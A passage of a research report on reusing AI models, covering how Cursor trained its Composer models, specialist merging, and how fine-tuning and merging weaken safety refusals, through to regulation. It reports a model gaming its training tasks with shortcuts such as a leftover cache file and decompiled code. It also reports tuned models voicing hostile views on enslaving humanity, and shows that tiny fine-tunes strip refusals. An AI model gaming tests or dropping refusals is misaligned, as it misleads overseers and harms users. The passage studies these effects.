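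One of the main changes addressed a weakness of RL on long tasks. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then finishes the job, its final score hardly drops, so it learns little from the mistake.

Cursor's solution was to insert a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and record how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. The hinted model becomes the teacher and the model without the hint becomes the student. Training then reduces the gap between their probabilities, which developers often measure as

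gap = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for each option, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the student gives a missing tool and a valid tool 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the gap falls to 0.04. This is distillation without a larger teacher, since the better answers come from the same model with a little more information.

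Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes took shortcuts. In one task it recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring and said they show why large-scale RL needs increasing care. Tuning can evidently give a model behaviors that tests of the base model would not have found.

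*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* judges Composer 2.5 to rival Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering for a fraction of the price. By then, however, Cursor was already working on a replacement for Kimi. It announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor had earlier said that a lack of compute was holding back its models. According to a summary of a talk by Robinson, published by AI Engineer (2026), Cursor also wanted full pretraining and data from outside coding partly because of weaknesses in Composer 2.5's behaviour.

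In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the training was under way and that the model was comparable in size to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 8 July that a launch was imminent. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) then described Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what the two companies could build together. It did not say whether Grok 4.6 came from the new pretraining run. Cursor has therefore moved into pretraining, but as part of a much larger company.

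Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, also had a political reason to change base models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. A company that builds on another developer's base model can lose access to the next one for reasons unrelated to quality.

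Composer is probably the best commercial example of reuse, and it supports the weak claim much better than the strong one. Cursor built two competitive products from one base model within four months of that model's release, without having to pretrain anything. But as soon as Cursor had access to enough chips, it chose to train a new base model.

### Specialists combined into one release

A general assistant needs many skills, unlike Composer, which needs to be good at one kind of work. Several developers now train these skills in separate specialist models and then combine them. Cohere, a Canadian company, merged the weights of such specialists to make Command A, a 111-billion-weight model it released in 2025. After pretraining the model and teaching it to follow instructions, Cohere trained six specialists from it, including ones for code, mathematics, safety and answering questions from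 retrieved documents. It merged them with a weighted average, trained a second set of specialists from the result with RL and related methods, and merged those too. A final stage of training on the combined model improved its general style and behaviour.

Cohere's technical report says the merged model kept most of the specialists' performance. In theory, merging should work well here because all the specialists started from the same weights and diverged only during post-training. Training specialists separately and merging them also let teams work in parallel and adjust the balance between skills by changing the merging weights, without more training. Cohere still did a large pretraining run to produce the shared base model.

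DeepSeek built V3.2, released in December 2025, by training specialist models and then training a final model on examples they wrote. Each specialist started from the same base and was trained with large-scale RL in one of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. According to the company, a model trained on the specialists' examples was only slightly worse than they were in their own fields, and a further round of RL removed the difference. That round covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, so the final training was still joint. DeepSeek put its post-training budget at more than a tenth of the cost of pretraining, which had covered 14.8 trillion tokens for the original V3 base.

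Examples written by a teacher show the student good solutions from start to finish, so they don't cover the situations the student gets into after making its own mistakes. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, addressed this in MiMo-V2-Flash, also released in December 2025. As DeepSeek later did for V4, Xiaomi had the student write its own answers and learn from the relevant teacher's probabilities for every token, including those after a mistake. An answer of 10,000 tokens gives the student 10,000 corrections, whereas ordinary RL might give it a single score for the whole answer.

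Xiaomi says that distilling the teachers into one model took less than a fiftieth of the compute of conventional fine-tuning and RL to reach the teachers' level. But the teachers must first be trained with conventional fine-tuning and RL. The figure shows that combining finished specialists takes little compute, which is useful to a company that wants to update one specialist and distil again. It is a much poorer guide to the total compute used for the model, which also included pretraining on 27 trillion tokens.

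Two companies chose this kind of distillation for their main models, which is moderate evidence that it works well at scale. DeepSeek chose not to merge weights for V4, but merging can still produce a competitive model, as it did with Command A. The better choice may therefore depend on how far RL has moved the specialists apart, and the amount of RL grew a great deal between early 2025 and 2026.

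These companies emphasise comparisons between the combined model and its own specialists. A small gap means that the combination lost little skill, but it doesn't show that separate training was better than training one model on all the tasks together with the same total compute. The BAR study made that comparison at a much smaller scale, and full joint retraining scored 1.4 points higher. The companies may have good practical reasons to accept a small loss, since separate training means a team working on mathematics doesn't have to wait for the team working on web search.

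### Self-reported scores and unpublished failures

The developer usually runs the tests in a case report, and small choices in the setup can affect the scores as much as the training does. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's. That 7.9-point difference is as large as Composer 2's gain over Composer 1.5 on the same test. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks Cursor gave to GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted these as failures. Cursor disclosed all of this and printed its rivals' self-reported figures beside its own. But CursorBench is private, which keeps its tasks out of other companies' training data and prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

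A more basic problem is the lack of a control. To find out what reuse contributed to Composer 2, someone would have to train a model from scratch with the same compute and data, or apply Cursor's recipe to several base models. No company would do this for a product at full scale. The closest thing to a control in Cursor's report is an experiment with three copies of a Qwen model, which varies only the amount of mid-training.

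Failures are also likely to be missing from public case reports. If 20 companies tuned an open model and three ended up with a competitive product, the public would probably see three announcements and little about the other 17. A reader could easily conclude that the method usually works, when it had worked 15% of the time. The actual success rate for large models is unknown.

Even successful products can be credited to the wrong method. If Fynn had not noticed the model name, outsiders might have assumed that Cursor had trained Composer 2 from scratch and counted it as evidence about that approach.

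## Experiments on whether safety survives fine-tuning and merging

Researchers can find out whether a model's safety survives fine-tuning or merging by testing the model before and after a single change. The results matter to anyone who builds on other people's models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that take fine-tuned models from public libraries and may use them without repeating the original safety training.

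### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful answers than before, although neither dataset was designed to encourage harm.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable this result is. They trained adapters for two small models from Meta and Mistral on the same two collections, after removing all questions about safety. They gave each version 440 harmful requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Both models fulfilled substantially more of the requests after training on either collection.

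However, its size varied with the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Meta model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A developer who tunes a model once and tests it once could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a safety measure.

Fraser and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training data with answers the Meta model had written. Training on these did far less damage, so the main cause seems to be the new content or its format rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. This is a problem for reuse, because developers usually fine-tune a model to train it on new content.

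In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop with much less data. They trained models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using LoRA adapters. Some of the models had first received extra safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
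|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama with 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama with about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

The second row matters most to anyone who hopes to reuse old test results. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples gave no harmful answers and looked safer than the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it was the less safe of the two. The original model's perfect score was therefore little help in predicting how well its refusals would survive.

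The results for full fine-tuning are probably worse than a careful developer would get. After 5,000 examples, the ordinary Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 68.6 to 28.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, and few companies would release such a model. The adapter results are more worrying in practice. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model with an adapter answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but still scored 65.3 on MMLU, so developers would have had little warning from tests of its ability.

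Training with adapters does not reliably preserve a model's safety, even on narrow tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training LoRA adapters on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. This agrees with the BAR study, in which mathematics data alone lowered the safety score. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a training method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals, and reports that this method kept the models much safer while achieving competitive mathematics scores.

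Choosing harmless data more carefully also helps only a little. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how much they pushed the weights in the same direction as harmful training data. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples still raised the ordinary Llama model's rate of harmful answers to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing the examples with another ranking method raised the rate to 66.7%.

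### Medical models and unreliable judges

Medicine is a useful test of specialised training because developers have made medical versions of many open models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two of these versions with the original models in Japanese conversations. Medical training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for one with 32 billion. The larger model's score fell more, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

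*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a result in the same direction, but on thinner evidence. A medically tuned Qwen model did worse than the model it was tuned from on every safety-related measure. For instance, its judgement changed with a patient's demographic details in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few cases, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

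*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical training consistently improved safety in one family of models, UltraMedical, and reduced it in three others. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the subject of the training data whether safety improved or declined.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety could change with the benchmark or the automated judge. Some tuned models responded to safety questions with incoherent text, which the judges scored unreliably. An incoherent model may count as safe because it gives no usable help, or as unsafe because it didn't refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring safety alongside the skill the developer wanted to add, which would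 at least exclude models that nobody would use.

### Why refusals are easier to lose than knowledge

Guo and colleagues explain the loss of safety by distinguishing a model's ability to recognise harmful content from how it responds to that content. In pretraining, a model learns a great deal about harmful subjects. Safety training then teaches it to refuse requests about them. Suppose that, at the start of an answer, the internal signal for refusing is 5 and the signal for complying is 4. If training on harmless data raises the compliance signal to 6, the model complies, even though the refusal signal is still 5.

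They found roughly this pattern when they decoded the signals at each layer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusing still rose in the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in models that take speech as input. Harmless training suppressed the models' refusals but did not impair their ability to detect harm.

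A second experiment is less convincing. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's signal from the safe model into the tuned one and restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the damage lies in the final layer. But that layer's signal almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

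The ease of repair is better evidence that harmless training did not erase what the models knew about harm, since such small changes could hardly have helped if it had. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero after training on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without more training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. It worked less well in the model with 256 safety examples, where the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%.

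The loss of safety is less serious for a developer who checks for it, because repair takes few resources. The repaired model still needs a full test, since a model can score zero for harmful answers by refusing everything that sounds dangerous, including harmless questions.

Models in these experiments retained knowledge better than refusals, but they still lost some. The ordinary Llama model lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and Qwen lost fewer than five. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations for the loss of refusals, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the weights. These are compatible with Guo and colleagues' account, and all of them suggest that a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

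### Emergent misalignment

Training on harmless data mostly makes a model more willing to do what users ask. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make the model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer here means one that goes against human interests, such as by giving violent advice.

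Researchers trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. About 20% of the tuned model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. When asked for philosophical reflections, the tuned model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity.

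The effect also appeared in an open coding model from Alibaba, and others have since reproduced it with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in a model with only half a billion weights, and in a larger model using a single rank-1 adapter. The size of the added part therefore doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour needs testing.

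According to Nature Asia's English summary, training on one bad task may reinforce bad behaviour more generally, but the mechanism is unknown. The behaviour also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal signals before tuning could partly predict which test questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. A reviewer might use these predictions to decide what to test first, but they are too weak to replace the tests.

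One of several remedies researchers have tried is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals while it runs. In the financial-advice experiment, the researchers took a vector for honesty from the original Llama model and applied it to the misaligned model in two ways.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3 |
| After training on risky financial advice | 40.7% | 46.2 |
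| With the first form of steering | 24.2% | 79.4 |
| With the second form of steering | 20.8% | 74.6 |

The steered model did better than the original on the honesty test, but it still gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the other questions. A developer who tested only what the remedy targeted would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

More training may work better. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports only partial recovery in models that also take images. In one example, the misalignment score for a description of a picture fell from 95 to 55 after such training. The description that scored 95 was about skydiving and was unrelated to the picture,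 so the judge may have been scoring incoherence as misalignment, the measurement problem that Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe.

Emergent misalignment is a smaller risk for most companies than the loss of refusals, because few deliberately train models on insecure code or reckless advice. But a large dataset can contain such material by accident, and a flawed RL reward can encourage narrow kinds of cheating, such as the shortcuts Composer 2.5 took in training.

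### Merging safe models with unsafe ones

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on a specialist model's lack of safety along with its skill. As a remedy, they generated examples of safety questions and of the specialist tasks, and chose the merging weights that did best on both.

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe this work in stronger terms in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, saying that a merged model can be highly misaligned even if each of its parts is safe. Their method, AlignMerge, limits how far a merge can move the weights in the directions that matter most for safety.

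The method starts from an instruction-tuned model and looks for the change in weights, δ, with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ λₖ‖δ − τₖ‖² + a‖Pδ‖² + b[max(0, S_min − S)]²

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists. In it, τₖ is the task vector of specialist k and λₖ is its importance. In the second term, P picks out the part of the change that lies in safety-sensitive directions. Roy and colleagues find these directions by measuring which weight changes most affect the model's probabilities on safety examples. The third term applies only if the merged model's safety score, S, falls below a chosen minimum, S_min. The constants a and b set the strength of the two safety terms.

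Suppose that a mathematics specialist changed two weights by +0.5 each, and that only the first affects refusals. With a = 4 and the safety score above its minimum, the cost is

(x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)² + 4x²

where x and y are the merged model's changes to the two weights. The lowest cost is at x = 0.1 and y = 0.5. The merge keeps all of the specialist's change to the second weight but only a fifth of its change to the first. This works well if the specialist's skill depends mostly on the second weight. If it needs the first as well, the developer has to choose between skill and safety.

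Roy and colleagues measure distances in the first term by their effect on the model's outputs. They derive that, without the two safety terms, the best solution is still a weighted average of the task vectors, although they present their distance measure as an advance on ordinary averaging. Any protection must therefore come from the safety terms and from the weights λₖ, which favour safer specialists.

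They tested the method by merging a safety-tuned model with specialists. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned original | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Safety-tuned model | 6.1% | 74.6 |
| First specialist | 25.8% | 82.4 |
| Second specialist | 24.1% | 83.1 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 82.0 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 81.5 |
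| SafeMerge | 11.8% | 80.9 |
| MergeAlign, from Hammoud and colleagues | 10.5% | 81.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |

The model merged by plain averaging was almost as toxic as the specialists. The individual models' toxicity rates average about 19%, and the merged model's rate was somewhat higher, which supports Hammoud and colleagues' warning. But both specialists were already more toxic than the original model, so these results do not test the stronger claim that merging safe models can produce an unsafe one.

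SafeMerge, an earlier method, keeps a specialist model's change to a layer if it points in a similar direction to the safety-tuned model's change, and otherwise uses the safety-tuned layer. Models merged with AlignMerge produced less toxic output and followed instructions better than those merged with SafeMerge. Removing the second term of AlignMerge's loss raised the share of toxic outputs to 14.7%, and removing the third raised it to 13.9%.

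The lead over MergeAlign is only 2.2 points, though, and Fraser and colleagues found that scores on a different test varied by nine points when only the random seed changed. Even the best merged model was more toxic than the safety-tuned model that went into it. A company that merges models should therefore not assume that the result will score as well on safety as its safest component.

### Blending a tuned model with its base

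A developer may also merge a model with an earlier version of itself. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this to make models less overconfident. Post-training had raised the models' average confidence on a set of hard science questions from about 40% to more than 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. Merging the tuned weights with the base model's weights reversed part of this increase, and some merged models were also more accurate than either the tuned or the base model.

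Blending made the models less safe. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. A higher ToxiGen score means safer handling of toxic content. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer.

| Share of tuned model | ToxiGen | WMDP | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
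| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| 100% (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

Replacing a tenth of the tuned model with the base model lowered its ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two thirds of the gain from post-training. Its instruction-following score fell by less than one point. A developer who tested only usefulness would have seen the blend as an improvement with almost no drawback.

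Hu and colleagues argue that such a blend is no riskier than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures nearly support this. For Qwen2.5 7B, the base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen and every blend scored lower, with a minimum of 57.8, though the gap is small and may be noise. The comparison also matters less to a company whose customers currently use the tuned model, because switching them to a blend would lower the score from 82.8 to about 58.

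Gemma's base model and the three blends closest to it all scored exactly 43.2 on ToxiGen, which suggests that the test has a floor and can't rank models near it.

WMDP scores barely changed in either model family. For Gemma, they stayed between 56.2 and 58.8 across all the blends. The base and fully tuned models scored almost the same, so post-training had left the hazardous knowledge in place and changed only how the model behaved.

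This difference between knowledge and behaviour explains most of the apparent conflict between the experiments. A model learns its knowledge from trillions of tokens and stores it across many weights, so a modest merge or a short round of training leaves most of it intact. Refusals come from a much smaller, later change, and a slight shift between two competing signals can reverse an answer. AlignMerge can preserve safety because it includes a safety-tuned model in the merge and, unlike a plain average, identifies and protects that change. The outcome also depends on the new data, which is why BAR's safety score could rise before its developers added a safety expert.

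### Removing hazardous knowledge

If refusals are fragile and knowledge is durable, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would be a more lasting safeguard. Deleting a FlexOlmo expert produces such a model only if the shared base never learned the same material.

In 2024, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced gradient routing, a pretraining method meant to keep hazardous material out of most of a model's weights. The developer labels some passages of text as hazardous and lets them change only a chosen set of weights, whereas in ordinary training any passage can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the chosen weights to zero and checks that the hazardous knowledge is gone. One training run can produce both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

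Some hazardous passages will go unlabelled, and these can change any weight. In practice, some of what the model learns from them still ends up in the chosen weights, because those weights are already active on that subject and help predict the text. This gives the method an advantage over deleting labelled passages, where anything the developer misses goes into the ordinary weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more biology for the same loss of other knowledge than deleting the biology passages from the training data did. Relearning the removed material also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method that fine-tunes a finished model to unlearn it. The models had at most a few hundred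 million weights, and nobody has shown that biology can be separated as cleanly in a frontier model, where biology, chemistry and general reasoning may depend on each other more.

The evidence for filtering pretraining data is better and comes from larger-scale experiments. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

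By contrast, Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples and about 25 updates to undo refusals. The experiments measured different things in different models, but the gap is so large that a base model that never learned something is probably a much more robust starting point than one that has learned to refuse.

Filtering pretraining data especially suits models that will be reused, because every adapter and fine-tuned version built on a filtered base model starts without the removed knowledge. One careful pretraining run could therefore protect all of them. Filtering also makes large pretraining runs more important, since a company that starts from someone else's base model can't go back and filter the data it was trained on.

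Filtering training data gives limited protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filters also miss some dangerous material. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, filtering reduced a model's lead over random guessing on a test of weapons knowledge by only about a third. Later developers can also restore the knowledge unintentionally. Olmo 3's mid-training used more than 300 times as many tokens as the longest attack on the filtered models, so even a small unfiltered share of such a corpus could matter.

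### Which test results carry over

Results from testing the base model for hazardous knowledge are the most likely to remain useful. If the base model scores well, a reviewer should assume that later versions also have the knowledge, unless someone has removed it and confirmed the removal. A low score is less likely to hold for later versions, because new data can add knowledge and RL can make a rare success reliable. Results from many attempts at each problem will therefore stay useful longer than results from a single attempt.

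Records of what a developer filtered out of pretraining also remain accurate after later training, but the model could still learn the excluded material from new data. Each new corpus therefore needs the same filter, and a short knowledge test should follow any mid-training.

After any change to the weights, including a small adapter or a blend with an older version, the developer should repeat both refusal tests and tests of general behaviour. The general tests should include questions far from the subject of the new training, where emergent misalignment appears. Both sets should be run on the exact version that will be released, after the last repair. If a decision depends on a difference of a few points, the developer needs several runs. A person should also read some of the answers, in case the judge has scored nonsense as safe.

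For a merged or modular model, tests of the separate parts can help a reviewer choose where to look and reject a part that is plainly unsafe. They can't replace a test of the assembled model, because parts that are harmless alone can be harmful together. A company that replaces one expert can therefore skip most of the training but much less of the safety testing. The tests may take only hours to run, so the company could still save a lot of calendar time if it has them ready and acts on the results.

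## Laws and company policies: which changes call for a new safety review

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can undo a model's refusals, so a developer can't rely on old safety tests after changing the weights. Whether the developer has to run new ones depends on who made the change, where the model is sold and, under most of the rules, how much compute went into training. Rules based on compute are much harder to apply to a model that several companies have tuned or merged than to one that a single company pretrained in one large run.

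### Europe: the original provider and everyone else

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

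The Act doesn't specify when changing a model makes someone its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission treats the large pretraining run and everything the provider then does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. On this view, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 are one model. The Commission says that techniques such as distillation and weight merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

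Later versions are still subject to review. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a new version is presumably one of those decisions. The provider must also track total training compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through RL.

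Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, agree to update their report on a model's risks when its abilities change materially, for example through more post-training. They agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They can do less, such as skipping the outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already fully assessed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. It must also create no materially different route to harm and have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

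The condition about safeguards is essential for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests with little effect on its abilities. A company that compared only benchmark scores could wrongly conclude that nothing important had changed.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The Commission considers that company a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this test never applies to the original provider. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes the threshold as high and expects companies to cross it only in exceptional circumstances.

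A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also assess its risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a lot to ask of a company that publishes its weights for anyone to tune.

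A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The lower threshold can be much stricter than the normal test. For example, the further training reported in *Thomson* used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 14 times the lower threshold but less than a third of the compute of any base model trained with more than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

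The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, since the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. But the threshold also depends on how much text the original developer trained on. Suppose two models have 8 billion weights each, one pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. Tuning on 400 billion tokens takes 40% of the first model's original compute and less than 3% of the second's. Only the company that tuned the first model would become a provider, although both companies used the same amount of compute for tuning.

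A chain of modifications could also escape the test. If each change is compared only with the model it started from, four companies in a row could each add 30% more compute. The total would nearly triple without any of them becoming a provider.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed very similar laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's has applied since January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' takes effect in stages from the same date.

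All three cover frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. All three count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications", so a developer can't stay below 10^26 by moving compute from pretraining to RL.

The first version of New York's law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, but an amendment removed that clause. This leaves a gap for distillation, one of the most effective forms of reuse, because a small model distilled from a frontier model may need far less than 10^26 operations for its own training.

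Compute determines which models these laws cover, but not when a changed model needs a new report. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the laws call large frontier developers, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

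Large developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, and the safety framework they must publish has to include how they decide. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. But a company can set a high threshold, so that few changes count as substantial, and still comply with the law by following it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to set a threshold at all.

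Deployment means making a model available to others, so internal use doesn't trigger a transparency report. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A time-based trigger suits reuse because a company may use many tuned versions internally before it releases one.

Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, however many models they release. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The required report does not have to include new tests of the models. If a company released a new version every seven weeks, about seven would appear between audits. The auditor could still notice that the company had treated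 all seven as minor changes, but this might happen months too late to affect their release.

### What the companies' policies use as triggers

Because the state laws leave so much to the companies, the triggers in the companies' own policies matter. These triggers have changed considerably, and several early versions were more specific than later ones.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one assessed. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. Another was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic has since replaced this policy with one built around regular risk reports.

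In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions dropped these intervals and rely on regular tests with an alert threshold, meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version is based mainly on deployment and capability. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as publishing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer apply as a result. Incremental updates and distilled models are covered only if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

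Basing the trigger for a safety review on capability makes sense when companies reuse existing models, because a little RL can change a model's performance more than a lot of pretraining. But a company has to run at least some tests on every version to know whether the trigger applies. The trigger can also miss a version that is no more capable than the last but refuses fewer harmful requests. The older triggers based on elapsed time were cruder, but they didn't require anyone to predict which small changes would matter.

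### Example: a base that supplied a quarter of the compute

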